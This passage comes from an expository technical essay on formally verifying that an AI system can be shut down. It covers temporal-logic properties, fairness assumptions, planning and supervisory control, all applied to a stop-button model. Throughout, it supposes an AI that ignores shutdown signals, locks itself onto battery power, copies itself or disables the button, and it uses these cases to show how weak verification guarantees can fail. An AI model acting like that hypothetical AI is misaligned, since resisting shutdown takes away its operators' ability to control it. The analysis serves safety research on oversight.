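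Even a system that involves no copying can need an infinite model. Suppose the relay's line wears out, so that the first press works with probability 1/4, the second with 1/9, the third with 1/16 and so on. The state has to include the number of presses so far, which makes the model infinite. Every press might work, so AG EF stopped holds, but the probability that all of them fail is (3/4)(8/9)(15/16)…, which equals 1/2.

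Conversely, AG EF stopped can be false even when the operator can make shutdown very likely. Suppose an operator can charge a backup battery for as long as they like before starting a shutdown, after which each attempt uses one unit of charge and works half the time. With n units, the shutdown succeeds with probability 1 − (1/2)^n, which the operator can bring as close to 1 as they want but never to 1. *Qualitative Analysis of VASS-Induced MDPs* calls this limit-sure reaching and gives a similar example with a counter. AG EF stopped is false here because the system can no longer reach stopped if the battery runs out before an attempt works, yet this operator is in a far better position than one who faces ten copies of the AI in the walk.

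### Stopping in time

The walk is relevant to real computers even though they are finite. Suppose there is room for at most 20 copies, and that at 20 an attempt to add another leaves the number unchanged. The chain is now finite, AG EF stopped still holds, and the system stops with probability 1, but this does not limit how long stopping can take.

Let d(i) be the mean number of steps needed to get from i copies to i − 1. At the cap, each step removes a copy with probability 1/3, so d(20) = 3. Below the cap, a step can also add a copy, which must be removed first, so d(i) = 3 + 2d(i + 1). Working down from 20, the mean time from one copy to none is 3(2^20 − 1), or about 3.1 million steps. At one step a minute, that is about six years, or about six million years if the cap is 40. About half of all runs stop quickly, before the copies have multiplied, and the rest take so long that they account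 for nearly all of the mean.

Probabilistic versions of CTL can put a limit on the number of steps. In course slides from TU Graz (2023), the property being checked changes from whether every path delivers a message to how likely the message is to be sent within n steps. In the relay version, a failed press takes two steps and a successful one takes three. From *run*, the system stops within three steps with probability 0.9, within five with probability 0.99 and within seven with probability 0.999. If the AI could still ignore the signal, the minimum probability of stopping would be 0 for every step limit.

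The limit has to come from outside the model, from how much the AI could do before it stops. If the operator takes a minute to notice a lost signal, and the AI needs 90 seconds to finish an irreversible transfer, there is time for two presses. The relevant probability is then 0.99, since stopping the system later would not undo the transfer.

Often there is no sharp deadline, and a more natural question is whether the system stops before something bad happens. The TU Graz slides include a question of this form, about reaching a destination without entering an unsafe area. Suppose that after each lost signal the AI has a 5% chance of completing the transfer before the next press. In each round the system stops with probability 0.9, the transfer goes through with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and otherwise the operator tries again. The transfer therefore comes first with probability 0.005/0.905,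 or about 0.55%. The operator can still stop the AI afterwards, so in this model too, AG EF stopped is true and the probability of eventually stopping is 1.

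## Fairness assumptions that turn possibility into a guarantee

In a finite Markov chain, AG EF stopped implies that the system stops with probability 1. If the probabilities are unknown, or some choices don't have any, engineers can get a similar result from a fairness assumption, which excludes infinite runs that neglect some possibility forever. Van Glabbeek and Höfner stress that this guarantee holds as long as the system behaves fairly, and that otherwise the verification establishes nothing. For shutdown, it therefore matters whose behaviour has to be fair.

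### Weak and strong fairness

Van Glabbeek and Höfner start from a collection of tasks, each of which is a set of transitions. A task is enabled in a state if at least one of its transitions leaves that state, and it occurs whenever the system takes one of them. For infinite runs, the two standard notions are:

- A run is weakly fair if every task that is enabled in all states from some point on occurs infinitely often.
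- A run is strongly fair if every task that is enabled in infinitely many states occurs infinitely often.

In linear-time logic, weak fairness toward a task means that if the task is eventually always enabled, it occurs infinitely often (FG enabled ⇒ GF occurs). Strong fairness means that the task occurs infinitely often even if it is only enabled infinitely often (GF enabled ⇒ GF occurs), so every strongly fair run is also weakly fair.

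Let each transition of the stop-button example be a task of its own. If the operator waits forever, the system stays in *run*, where pressing is always enabled and never occurs, so this run violates weak fairness. Now suppose that the operator always presses, the line always delivers and the AI always ignores the signal. Complying is enabled in every third state and never occurs. This run is weakly fair, because no transition is enabled all the time, but it violates strong fairness. (It also neglects waiting and losing the signal. If the operator sometimes waits and the line sometimes loses a signal, complying is the only transition that the run neglects.)

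Weak fairness can depend on how finely the model divides up the system's actions. Take the AI that can continue or halt itself after each task. Weak fairness toward halting makes it stop, because halting stays enabled until it occurs. But suppose an engineer splits "continue" into choosing a task and carrying it out, and the AI can halt only before it chooses. Halting is then enabled only every other step, so a weakly fair run can go on forever. Van Glabbeek and Höfner find this defect in every weak notion they survey.

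The choice of tasks matters even more. The survey covers six ways of choosing them, including one task per transition and one task per component. If the whole AI is one component, its task contains both complying and ignoring. An AI that ignores every signal performs this task infinitely often, so strong fairness toward components, which does not constrain which step a component takes, does not exclude the run. It does help with the AI that consists of a worker and a stop handler. The handler is a component with only one possible step, so it must eventually take that step if signals keep arriving.

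### Full fairness

One could try to strengthen strong fairness by excluding every run that visits some set of states only finitely often even though that set always remains reachable. Van Glabbeek and Höfner show that this excludes too much, using a program that counts upwards and freely sets a bit to 0 or 1 at each step. For any run of this program, the set of states with the same counts but the opposite bits is always reachable in one step, yet the run never visits it. The assumption therefore excludes every run of the program.

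To rule this out, they require a fairness notion to be feasible, meaning that every finite run can be extended to a fair one. *Fairness and Hyperfairness* (Lamport, 2000) defines fairness by essentially this condition.

Van Glabbeek and Höfner use the term "full fairness" for a rule about goals, not one that excludes particular runs. Under this rule, a goal counts as guaranteed exactly when AG EF goal holds, so "stopping always remains possible" and "the system will stop" have the same truth value in every model.

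No feasible assumption can guarantee more goals than this. Suppose AG EF stopped is false, as in the version of the example with the state *locked*. Then some finite run leads to a state from which the system can't stop. The system can't have stopped earlier in that run, because nothing leads out of *stopped*. Since the assumption is feasible, some fair run begins with this finite run. That fair run never stops, so the assumption does not guarantee stopping.

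On finite systems, strong fairness toward every transition guarantees everything that full fairness does. The proof uses each state's distance from the goal, which in the example is 3 for *run*, 2 for *sent* and 1 for *received*. An infinite run through a finite system must visit some state infinitely often. If that state is at distance n > 0, one of its transitions leads to a state at distance n − 1. Strong fairness makes this transition occur infinitely often, so the run also visits the closer state infinitely often. The same reasoning applies to each closer state, so the run reaches *stopped*. Starting from *run*, strong fairness therefore requires the operator to press, the line to deliver and the AI to comply.

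An infinite system must also meet the condition that every infinite run that avoids the goal contains a loop. The model of an AI that copies itself does not meet it. If the number of copies always rises, the run visits each state once and skips no transition infinitely often, so it is strongly fair. Under full fairness, stopping still counts as guaranteed, even though the probabilistic version of that model may never stop.

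Between strong and full fairness lies hyperfairness, which Spronck, Luttik and Willemse (2024), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness in Modal μ-Calculus Formulae*, describe as the assumption that an action occurs infinitely often if it can always become enabled. In the stop-button example, hyperfairness toward complying is enough to make every run stop. Until the AI complies, some path to complying always exists, even while the operator is only waiting. An assumption that mentions only the AI's move thus also makes the operator press and the line deliver. (Lamport expects hyperfairness to be of theoretical interest at most.)

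### Whose fairness the guarantee needs

An engineer who assumes strong fairness toward every transition of the example can conclude that every fair run stops. The model still contains the run in which the AI ignores every signal, but the fairness assumption excludes it. If the engineer wanted to show that the AI complies, the argument is circular, because it assumes that the AI does.

Narrower assumptions discard fewer runs:

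| Strong fairness toward | How a run can still avoid stopping |
|---|---|
| nothing | the operator gives up pressing, the line loses every signal from some point on, or the AI ignores every signal |
| deliver | the operator gives up pressing, or the AI ignores every signal |
| deliver and press | the AI ignores every signal |
| deliver, press and comply | not at all |

If the fairness assumption covers only the environment, the AI can still ignore every signal, and the guarantee fails. A full guarantee requires an assumption about each of the three moves on the witness path, and therefore about the owner of each move. If a relay replaces the AI's choice, assumptions about the operator and the line are enough.

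Van Glabbeek and Höfner warn against careless fairness assumptions with a similar case. Bob constantly tries to phone Alice, who can either answer or do something else, such as eat an apple. Weak, strong and full fairness all guarantee that the two will talk. Even fairness toward components guarantees this, because a successful call also involves Bob, who must get his turn. But Alice may have broken up with Bob and never answer. Van Glabbeek and Höfner see nothing in physics to support the belief that trying often enough leads to success, and consider fairness assumptions unwarranted by default.

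Fairness can also exclude a realistic run and keep an impossible one. Spronck and colleagues model a coffee machine on which two kinds of run never deliver an order. In one, the machine brews infinitely many cups for a single order, which is impossible. In the other, the user keeps switching between card and cash and never pays, which a real user could do. Strong fairness toward actions excludes the user's run, because paying in cash is enabled infinitely often and never occurs. It keeps the impossible run, because the machine uses the same "brew" action for every cup, including the last, and that action occurs infinitely often.

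One remedy is to list the actions that somebody else can withhold. Van Glabbeek (2020), in *Reactive Temporal Logic*, adds such a list to every verdict, along with the fairness assumption in use. His example is a vending machine that alternately takes a coin and produces a pretzel. In ordinary temporal logic, it is true both that every coin leads to a pretzel and that every pretzel leads to another coin. Once the coin is listed as an action that the environment can block, only the claim that every coin leads to a pretzel remains true.

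Van Glabbeek and Höfner revise their definition of full fairness for systems with blockable actions. The revised definition requires that the goal be reachable from every reachable state by a path with no blockable transitions. If complying is blockable, there is no such path from *received* to *stopped*, so no feasible fairness assumption guarantees shutdown.

### Plans that keep trying

Researchers in automated planning make a similar assumption when an action can have several outcomes. A policy chooses the action in each state, and the environment determines the outcome. In *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions*, Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2021) define a strong solution as a policy that reaches the goal on every run that follows it, and a strong cyclic solution as one that keeps the goal reachable from every state it can lead to. With a strong cyclic solution,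 AG EF goal holds once the policy has fixed the planner's choices.

A policy is strong cyclic exactly when all fair runs that follow it reach the goal. A run is fair if, whenever it visits a state infinitely often, every possible outcome of the policy's action in that state follows infinitely often. *The Planning Spectrum* (2011) describes the same condition as a game with two turns. A hostile player chooses the outcomes for any finite time, and then a player who favours the goal takes over. An AI that ignores every signal acts as the hostile player forever, which violates the fairness condition.

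The policy "press whenever the system is in *run*" is strong cyclic, because the planner leaves the outcomes in *sent* and *received* open and *stopped* therefore remains reachable from every state. A planner that accepts strong cyclic solutions would report that the operator can achieve shutdown, treating the AI's refusal like a robot's failure to grip a block. A planner that accepts only strong solutions would reject the policy even with the relay, because the line might lose every signal.

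Rodriguez and colleagues point out that planners of either kind build in their fairness assumption, so users can't combine the two. Their own planner takes the assumptions as part of the problem description. In the stop-button example, the outcomes in *sent* could be fair and those in *received* adversarial. No policy then solves the original problem, but pressing repeatedly solves the version with the relay. *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* (2018) gives a small example of mixed assumptions, where an agent on a grid must get past an opponent who stands in front of it. The agent succeeds by moving up and down until it leaves the opponent behind, a policy that is neither strong nor strong cyclic.

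The assumptions of Rodriguez and colleagues can also be conditional. Each has the form A/B, where A and B are sets of actions. If a run takes an action from A infinitely often in some state, and takes actions from B only finitely often, then every outcome of the first action must follow infinitely often. Suppose a model of the self-copying AI records only whether any copies are left. If deletion is in A and copying is in B, repeated deletion eventually leaves no copies, provided that the AI makes new ones only finitely often. The assumption does not apply to an AI that never stops copying itself.

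### Stochastic and state-action fairness

Aminof and colleagues distinguish two readings of "every outcome eventually occurs." Under stochastic fairness, every possible outcome has some positive probability, perhaps unknown, and the policy must achieve the goal with probability 1. State-action fairness applies to a single run. If the run takes an action in a state infinitely often, each possible outcome must follow infinitely often. When the goal is to reach certain states, they prove that the two readings accept the same policies, as long as the policies need only finite memory. An engineer who only wants the system to reach *stopped* can therefore use either.

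The readings differ for goals that involve a pattern over time. In the paper's example, a system moves between three positions in a row. From either end it moves to the middle, and from the middle it can move to either end. The goal is to be on the left and then on the left again two steps later. A run that repeats left, middle, right, middle forever never achieves this goal, yet it is state-action fair because it leaves the middle in both directions infinitely often. Under stochastic fairness, the system achieves the goal with probability 1. Stochastic fairness ensures that any finite sequence of steps that is possible infinitely often eventually occurs, while state-action fairness ensures this only for single steps.

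A precaution against false alarms could cause the same problem for a stop button. Suppose the relay cuts the power only after two signals in a row get through, and the line delivers every second signal and loses the rest, a pattern that periodic interference could plausibly produce. If the model has a single state *sent*, and the requirement is a formula about two deliveries in a row, this run is state-action fair but never meets the requirement. If the model instead has a separate copy of *sent* for a press that follows a successful one, the line always loses the signal in that copy, although it could deliver it. The same run is then no longer fair, so the fairness assumption excludes it and guarantees shutdown, even though the line behaves identically in both models.

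Aminof and colleagues trace errors in three published papers to such a step. The papers' algorithms combine the planning problem with an automaton that tracks progress toward the goal. The added states change which runs are state-action fair, so the algorithms can report a solution where none exists. The algorithms are correct under stochastic fairness.

### When fairness is a reasonable assumption

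A fairness assumption is easier to justify if some mechanism makes it true. Van Glabbeek and Höfner (2015), in *Progress, Fairness and Justness in Process Algebra*, treat fairness as a property of schedulers that repeatedly choose between tasks. Whoever writes the scheduler can build fairness in, but taking tasks in rotation does not guarantee strong fairness. Van Glabbeek and Höfner's later survey describes a clerk who serves three windows in rotation. A customer at the third window always arrives just after the clerk starts serving the first and leaves just before the clerk finishes with the second, so the clerk never serves this customer. The survey cites a result that a strongly fair scheduler for n windows needs at least n! storage states, while a weakly fair one needs only n. For ten windows, that is at least 3,628,800 states compared with 10.

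A stop handler that is ready to run only at brief moments could miss its turn in the same way. If engineers keep the stop request pending and the handler ready until the handler has run, simple rotation will reach it.

Assuming fairness is also reasonable for repeated, independent faults. Van Glabbeek and Höfner call it indispensable for verifying the alternating bit protocol. If the channel could lose every message, every such protocol would fail, and the engineer would learn nothing about mistakes in the protocol's logic. The same reasoning supports assuming that a noisy line eventually delivers a signal, but not that a cut cable does.

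For components that don't interfere with each other, a weaker assumption called justness is enough. Justness requires that once a transition is enabled, at least one of the components it needs eventually takes part in some transition. In van Glabbeek and Höfner's example, Alice and Bob phone each other endlessly in London while Cateline wants to eat a croissant in Paris. A model that covers both cities has a run in which only phone calls happen. Justness excludes this run because the calls don't involve Cateline. Van Glabbeek and Höfner think justness is usually warranted, unlike weak or strong fairness.

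A timer that can cut the AI's power without needing anything from the AI is in Cateline's position, so justness is enough to guarantee that the timer eventually cuts the power. Justness does not guarantee that the AI complies with a shutdown signal, because an AI that ignores the signal has already taken part in a transition.

Which components interfere can depend on details of the hardware. *Just Verification of Mutual Exclusion Algorithms with (Non-)Blocking and (Non-)Atomic Registers* (van Glabbeek, Luttik and Spronck, 2026) uses justness to check more than a dozen algorithms that keep threads from using a shared resource at the same time. It considers six models of shared memory, which differ partly in whether one thread's read can hold up another thread's write. If the stop signal is a write to memory that the AI reads constantly, justness guarantees the write only if reads cannot block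 it. The paper also does not assume that a thread will request the resource, since it may never want it. Claims about shutdown should likewise not assume that an operator will decide to press the button.

If an AI has aims that shutdown would frustrate, neither a scheduler nor independent noise determines whether it complies. Many AI systems choose their outputs partly at random, which could give every shutdown signal some chance of success. This randomness helps guarantee shutdown only if that chance stays above some fixed minimum, and a developer would need separate evidence that it does.

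No finite test can refute the fairness assumption. Because fairness is feasible, any finite series of ignored signals is the start of some fair run, so an AI that has ignored a million signals in a row has not yet violated the assumption. Lamport observes that we would have to watch a real system forever to find out whether it has a property of this kind.

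## Lamport's case for requiring a response instead of a possibility

A fairness assumption keeps AG EF stopped as the requirement and excludes runs on which stopping stays possible but never happens. Lamport thinks a possibility is the wrong thing to require of a system. *Proving Possibility Properties* (Lamport, 1998) gives the example of a user who can press "q" on a keyboard, after which a "q" can appear on the screen. Proving this seems pointless, since users can always press the key and gain little from knowing that the letter might appear. Two other properties seem to cover what they want: no "q" appears unless somebody has typed one, and whenever somebody types a "q", one eventually appears.

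The requirement that no unwanted "q" appears is a safety property, which means any run that violates it does so at a definite step. The requirement that a typed "q" eventually appears is a liveness property, which requires something to happen but sets no deadline.

### Cash machines and meteorites

In a commentary on *Proving Possibility Properties*, Lamport starts from the premise that people want a system to never give a wrong answer and to eventually give an answer. He says they have no interest in knowing that it might give the right answer.

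Some requirements do seem to be about possibility. For example, a bank's customers should be able to withdraw money from a cash machine. Lamport replies that possibility alone is too easy to satisfy, because a medium-sized meteorite could hit the machine and let him take money without having an account. What customers need is that if they press the right sequence of buttons, they get their money. The requirement is conditional, even though the English sentence has no "if" in it. (The power failure that made AG EF stopped true of an AI with a useless button is a meteorite of this kind.)

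Laws can have the same ambiguity. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be "capable of interruption" through a stop button or something similar. "Capable" could mean only that some path through the button leads to a halt, which would be of little use to the person pressing it, or it could mean that pressing the button always leads to a halt.

Lamport also has an explanation for the popularity of possibility properties. Process algebras, which are formal languages for describing communicating processes, can typically express safety but not liveness. A system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. People who use these languages can't exclude it by stating that the system must act, so they require an implementation to allow all the behaviours that the specification allows, which shows that the system might act. CTL doesn't have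 this limitation, since it can express liveness with AF, so the explanation does not justify using AG EF stopped.

### What possibility is good for

Lamport wrote the paper after learning that Bob Kurshan, whom he considered very reasonable, regularly used a model checker to verify possibility properties. He concluded that these checks can reveal errors in the model. A specification of a cash machine need not state that users can press its buttons, because it does not specify the users. But the mathematical model includes both the machine and a user, so it would be wrong if the user could never press a button. In general, a model should permit every event that the system cannot prevent.

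Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, keeps this position and recommends a simple check. The engineer asks a model checker to confirm that the event never happens, hoping it will find a run in which the event does happen. Such a run shows only that the event can happen at least once. Lamport grants that showing the event always remains possible would be more useful, but thinks people are more likely to do the easier check.

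The book describes one way to use a possibility in verifying a system. Suppose that AG EF stopped is true and an engineer wants to prove a safety property, such as "the AI never deletes the backups". It is enough to prove the property for runs that stop. Any violation would occur at a definite step, and from there the run could continue to *stopped*, producing a run that stops and contains the same violation. It does not matter who would choose the path to *stopped*, because nobody has to take it. Lamport knows of no other case in which a possibility helps to verify that a system is correct.

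### Proving that something is always possible

Lamport works in a linear-time logic, which has no formula for "P is always possible" that works for every system. His 1998 paper shows how to prove it for one system at a time. The engineer adds restrictions on how the system behaves and proves two things:

- Every run that obeys the restrictions reaches P again and again.
- Every finite run of the original system can continue in a way that obeys them.

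It follows that from any point in any run, some continuation reaches P.

In the paper's example, two numbers x and y start at 0. At each step the system raises or lowers x by 1. If x is 0, it can raise or lower y by 1 instead. To prove that y = 17 is always possible, Lamport requires that from some point on, the system keeps moving x towards 0 and then moves y towards 17. The system can start obeying this rule at any time, and will then reach y = 17.

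The 2025 book uses only strong fairness conditions as restrictions. In the four-state example, these could be strong fairness toward pressing, delivering and complying. The proof that every fair run stops then also proves that stopping is always possible. Real runs don't have to be fair, because the fair run is only an example of how a run could continue.

The restrictions also show that the proof relies on the choices of the operator, the line and the AI. If restricting the operator's choices alone were enough, the proof would establish the much stronger claim that the operator can bring about a stop whatever the line and the AI do.

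### A response property for the stop button

Lamport's advice for the cash machine carries over to shutdown. Instead of AG EF stopped, the engineer requires

AG(sent → AF stopped)

The response property requires that whenever the operator has pressed the button, every path leads to *stopped*. The four-state system violates it because the AI can ignore the signal. The property holds if the line is reliable and the relay replaces the AI's choice, because every path from *sent* then leads to *stopped*.

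A safety property would not be enough. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists requirements for harnesses, the programs that run tools at a language model's request. One requirement is that no new tool or request starts after a stop. A harness could meet it even if a tool already running never stopped. Joshi's own harness passed the test for this requirement but failed the wider checklist item, a stop that is "true everywhere".

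The response property also holds in any system where nobody can press the button. If we delete the press transition from the four-state system, *sent* becomes unreachable and the property holds trivially. The engineer must therefore check separately that pressing is always available.

Research on the shutdown problem, or how to design AI agents that people can turn off, makes a similar division. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) asks for agents that shut down on request and do not try to prevent requests. The second condition is weaker than availability, because an agent can meet it even when a cut cable prevents a request.

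Lamport's book distinguishes two meanings of "always available" for a user's input, and neither quite fits the stop button. The formula EX sent means "some next state is *sent*".

| Requirement | Meaning | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| AG EX sent | a press is possible at every moment | false in *received*, where the signal has already arrived |
| AG EF EX sent | some path always leads to a chance to press | the path may depend on the AI |
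| AG AF(stopped ∨ EX sent) | every path leads to a chance to press or to *stopped* | none for this example, if the operator owns the press |

The second requirement is too weak. Suppose that the line is reliable and the relay is in place, but the AI may disable the button whenever the operator waits, and can enable it again later or never. Some path always leads back to a working button, so AG EF EX sent is true. The response property and AG EF stopped are also true, yet the AI can keep the button disabled forever. The third requirement is false of this system, so it is the one to use.

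### From the pair to enforcement

Together, the response property and the third requirement imply that the operator can enforce stopping, meaning that the operator has a strategy that leads to *stopped* whatever the other parties do. The strategy is to press once, at the first opportunity. From any reachable state, every path leads either to *stopped* or to a state in which a press is possible. When a press is possible, the operator presses, which takes the system to *sent*, and from there every path leads to *stopped*.

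The argument needs some conditions that the two formulas do not express:

- Whenever a press is possible, the operator alone must decide whether it happens. If the AI could act first, it might do so every time.
- The response property must hold on all paths. If it holds only on fair ones, the operator can enforce stopping only if the fairness assumption is true.
- The model must include every way in which the real line, relay and AI can behave after a press. Extra behaviour in the model does no harm to the response property, but the press transition has to exist in the real system.

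The operator must also use the strategy, because a guarantee about what happens after someone presses a stop button doesn't help if nobody presses it. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later.

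### At most two lost signals

The converse fails, because an operator may be able to enforce stopping even when the response property is false. Suppose the relay is in place and the line can lose signals, but never more than two in a row. The model must now include the number of successive losses, so it has three versions of *run* and three of *sent*.

| State | Losses in a row so far | Further presses needed at most | AF stopped |
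|---|---|---|---|
| run | 0 | 3 | false |
| sent | 0 | 2 | false |
| run | 1 | 2 | false |
| sent | 1 | 1 | false |
| run | 2 | 1 | false |
| sent | 2 | 0 | true |

If the operator keeps pressing, the system stops within three presses, even if an opponent chooses which signals to lose. But suppose the operator presses once, the line loses the signal, and the operator gives up. This run visits *sent* and never reaches *stopped*, so AG(sent → AF stopped) is false. The A in AF ranges over the operator's later choices as well as everyone else's, so the operator's change of mind counts as a failure of the system.

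A circuit breaker gives a simpler counterexample. If the AI ignores every signal but the operator can cut the power while the system is in *run*, the operator can enforce stopping even though pressing the button has no effect.

One remedy is to change the machine so that the console resends the signal automatically after the first press. The operator can then no longer give up halfway, and the response property becomes true. This is probably the better design for a stop button, since an operator in an emergency may not be able to keep checking whether the signal arrived.

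The other remedy is to change the condition. Lamport's version of the cash-machine requirement mentions the right *sequence* of buttons, and for the lossy line the right sequence is up to three presses. The linear-time formula GF sent → F stopped captures this by requiring the system to stop if the operator keeps pressing forever. It is true on every path of the version with at most two losses, but false in the original system, where the AI can ignore every signal.

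More generally, if the operator has any strategy that enforces stopping, then "if the operator follows this strategy, the system stops" is true on every path. Response and enforcement therefore differ because the response condition is fixed in advance as a single press. If the engineer may search for the right condition, the claim again involves an existential quantifier, but it ranges over the operator's strategies, not over paths that anyone might have to choose.

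### The branching-time reply

Defenders of branching-time logic can answer that Lamport's approach still depends on a possibility. Lamport classes "the action is always enabled" as a safety property because a violation occurs at a definite step. But he defines an action as enabled in a state if there is a next state to which the action leads, and that "there is" is the existential quantifier in EX sent.

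Emerson and Halpern argue that if a logic cannot assert that alternative paths exist, the engineer must ensure it by some means outside the logic. They consider this especially important when a program generates a system from its specification. A program given only the response property could satisfy it with a system that has no working button. Lamport's separate check of the model is one such means outside the logic, and it works only if somebody remembers to do it.

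Lamport's approach still makes the possibility much smaller. EF stopped needs a path of three moves with three owners, while EX sent needs only one move. But the formula doesn't specify who owns that move. Suppose the line is reliable and the relay is in place, but the button is a control on a screen, and the AI decides whether to pass a click on as a press. The transitions are the same, so the response property and the availability requirement are both still true. But the operator can't enforce stopping, because the AI can refuse to pass on any click.

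Availability therefore has to be stated about someone. Van Glabbeek (2021), in *Modelling Mutual Exclusion in a Process Algebra with Time-outs*, shows how to do this without a path quantifier. His vending machine must give a pretzel for every coin, and it must also accept the next coin after each pretzel if the user is always eager to insert one. Van Glabbeek finds a machine that doesn't meet this second requirement "rather unsatisfactory".

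For the stop button, the corresponding requirement is that if the operator is always eager to press, every path reaches *sent* or *stopped*. An AI that can keep the button disabled violates this, and so does one that can refuse to pass on clicks, because the requirement assumes only that the operator is eager. The engineer can state the requirement only after deciding which actions belong to the operator.

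## Repairs that keep the existential quantifier but restrict who may act

An engineer who has decided which actions belong to the operator can also keep EF *stopped* and restrict which moves may appear on the witness path. Control engineers and computer scientists developed several such restrictions, mostly with factories, embedded software and vending machines in mind. Each one excludes some unwanted help from the path to *stopped* but still allows other help.

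### Events that a supervisor can disable

In supervisory control theory, a program generates a controller from a model of a machine, called the plant, and a set of requirements. The controller, or supervisor, observes the events in the plant and disables some of those that could come next. Eclipse's *Synthesis guarantees*, a tutorial for the Eclipse Supervisory Control Engineering Toolkit (ESCET), uses the example of a machine with a button and a motor. The supervisor can keep the motor from turning on, for instance when somebody is standing near the machine, so the motor's events are controllable. It can't physically stop the operator from pushing the button, so the button's events are uncontrollable. The modeller decides which label each event gets. (The formal definition of a supervisor that respects these labels varies, and Keiren and Reniers (2025), in *Overview of Controllability Definitions*,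 compare the versions in the literature.)

A standard supervisor can disable events but can't make them happen. If it sat between the operator and the AI, it could block a press of the shutdown button but couldn't press it. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) proposes letting the supervisor also force certain events, which then preempt others.

The modeller also marks some states, typically those in which the plant has finished a task. A system is nonblocking if every reachable state has a path to a marked state. Eclipse's examples of why this matters include always being able to turn off a machine. If *stopped* is the only marked state, nonblocking is equivalent to AG EF stopped.

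Control engineers openly acknowledge that nonblocking is a weak guarantee. In *Supervisory Control with Progressive Events*, Ware and Malik describe it as the ability of all components to complete their tasks "cooperatively". According to *Supervisory Control*, the documentation for another synthesis tool, MTSA, marked states stay reachable, but uncontrollable events may prevent the system from ever reaching one.

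To generate a supervisor, the program first finds the states that cannot reach a marked state and labels them bad. It also labels a state bad if an uncontrollable event leads from it to a bad state, since the supervisor could not prevent that event. The supervisor disables every controllable event that leads to a bad state. This may cut other states off from the marked ones, so the program repeats the calculation until nothing changes. The result is the least restrictive supervisor, meaning it disables no more events than necessary.

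This procedure treats the other parties in two different ways. To keep the system out of traps, it assumes that any uncontrollable event may occur at the worst moment. To show that a marked state is reachable, it assumes that the same events will occur whenever they help. In the four-state example, every state can reach *stopped*, so no state is bad and the least restrictive supervisor disables nothing. The controlled system therefore satisfies the requirement even though the AI can ignore every signal.

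Nonblocking is useful when a program generates a controller from a conditional requirement, such as "if the operator keeps pressing, the system stops". A controller could satisfy this by disabling the button, because the condition would then never be true. *On the relation between reactive synthesis and supervisory control of non-terminating processes* (Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar, 2019) discusses this loophole in general. Supervisory control avoids it by requiring that the plant always remain able to do what the condition assumes. This requirement is again a statement about what is possible, used as Emerson and Halpern recommend.

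### A board game that anyone can reset

Ware and Malik show how a generated supervisor can exploit the weakness of nonblocking. In their example, a computer player and an opponent take turns in a board game. A state is marked if the computer has won or the game has ended without a winner. A nonblocking supervisor keeps the computer out of lost positions, because no marked state is reachable from them.

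Suppose the environment can reset the game to its initial position at any time. If the game can end well from the initial position, every position can reach a marked state through a reset. The least restrictive supervisor therefore allows moves after which defeat is certain unless the environment resets the game.

Ware and Malik's second example is a manufacturing cell, where a user sets a switch to choose between two types of product. After the user changes the switch, at most one product of the other type may leave the cell. The least restrictive supervisor lets the machine make either type regardless of the switch. If the product is the wrong type, the supervisor holds it back until the user changes the switch again. The system is nonblocking because the user might change it, but Ware and Malik consider it unreasonable to override the user's choice in this way.

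One repair is to label some events as progressive. A system is nonblocking with progressive events if, from every reachable state, some path leads to a marked state using progressive events alone. In the examples, resets and changes of the switch are not progressive. They can still occur, and the supervisor must handle the states they lead to, but a path that needs them to finish a task does not count. The new supervisor for the cell stops the machine from making a second product while another is on its way out.

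Whether an event is progressive does not depend on whether it is controllable. The opponent's moves in the board game are uncontrollable but still count as progressive, so the game may need the opponent's help to end.

Checking the new property requires only a small change to the backward search. The search still starts from the marked states, but it adds a state only if a progressive event leads from that state into the current set. The system passes if the search finds every state reachable by events of any kind. This takes no longer than the ordinary search, since there are fewer transitions to follow. A least restrictive supervisor still exists, so tools can generate one as before.

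### Progressive events and the stop button

A bad supervisor can satisfy the ordinary requirement but fail the repaired one. In the version of the four-state example where the AI can also move to *locked* after receiving a signal, suppose that locking switches the AI to a battery. Before then, a power failure in *run* would stop it. The supervisor can disable the button, which is a control on a screen, but all other events are uncontrollable.

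*Locked* is a bad state because nothing leads out of it. *Received* is bad because the AI may move to *locked*, and *sent* is bad because the line may deliver the signal. The supervisor therefore has to disable the button. The system can still reach *stopped* from *run* through a power failure, so the controlled system is nonblocking. The program thus meets the requirement that shutdown stay possible, but it does so by disabling the stop button and leaving a power failure as the only way to stop.

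If power failures are not progressive, *run* cannot reach *stopped* once the button is off, so *run* is also bad. No supervisor then meets the requirement, which is the correct result for this system.

In the original example, the result depends on which of the three moves on the witness path are progressive:

| Progressive events | States the backward search finds |
|---|---|
| press, deliver, comply | all four |
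| deliver, comply | stopped, received, sent |
| press, comply | stopped, received |
| press, deliver | stopped |

The example passes only if complying is progressive, and treating it as progressive means relying on the AI. Otherwise the search ends at once, because complying is the only way into *stopped*. If a relay replaces the AI's choice, the example passes if pressing, delivering and the relay's step are progressive.

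That verdict still relies on luck, because it is the same whether the line loses nine signals in ten or none. The engineer can't fix this by removing the label from delivery, because *Sent* would then have no progressive event and the system would fail even with a perfect line. The label belongs to the event, so it doesn't show whether another event could happen instead.

In a finite system, we can read the list of progressive events as a list of fairness assumptions. The earlier proof that strong fairness makes every run reach its goal used each state's distance from the goal. If we measure that distance along progressive events only, the same proof shows that strong fairness toward the progressive transitions is enough to guarantee *stopped*. An engineer who labels an event as progressive should therefore be willing to assume that its owner won't withhold it forever.

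### A button that the code never reads

Implementing a supervisor in software raises a different problem. A supervisor may leave several controllable events enabled at once, but a program has to issue one command at a time. Dietrich, Malik and colleagues (2002), in *Implementation considerations in supervisory control*, study implementations that enable at most one controllable event at a time, and look for conditions under which all of them are nonblocking. Ware and Malik attribute to this work a property called nonblocking under control.

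The idea is that a program can issue several commands in quick succession, so an outside event is unlikely to occur between them. A path therefore counts only if each of its events is either controllable or occurs in a state where no controllable event is enabled. Every reachable state must have such a path to a marked state.

Eclipse's *Non-blocking under control check* illustrates this with a controller that has two actions and a button. *Halt* is the only marked state.

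| State | Event | Kind | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | first action | controllable | Done1 |
| Done1 | second action | controllable | BothDone |
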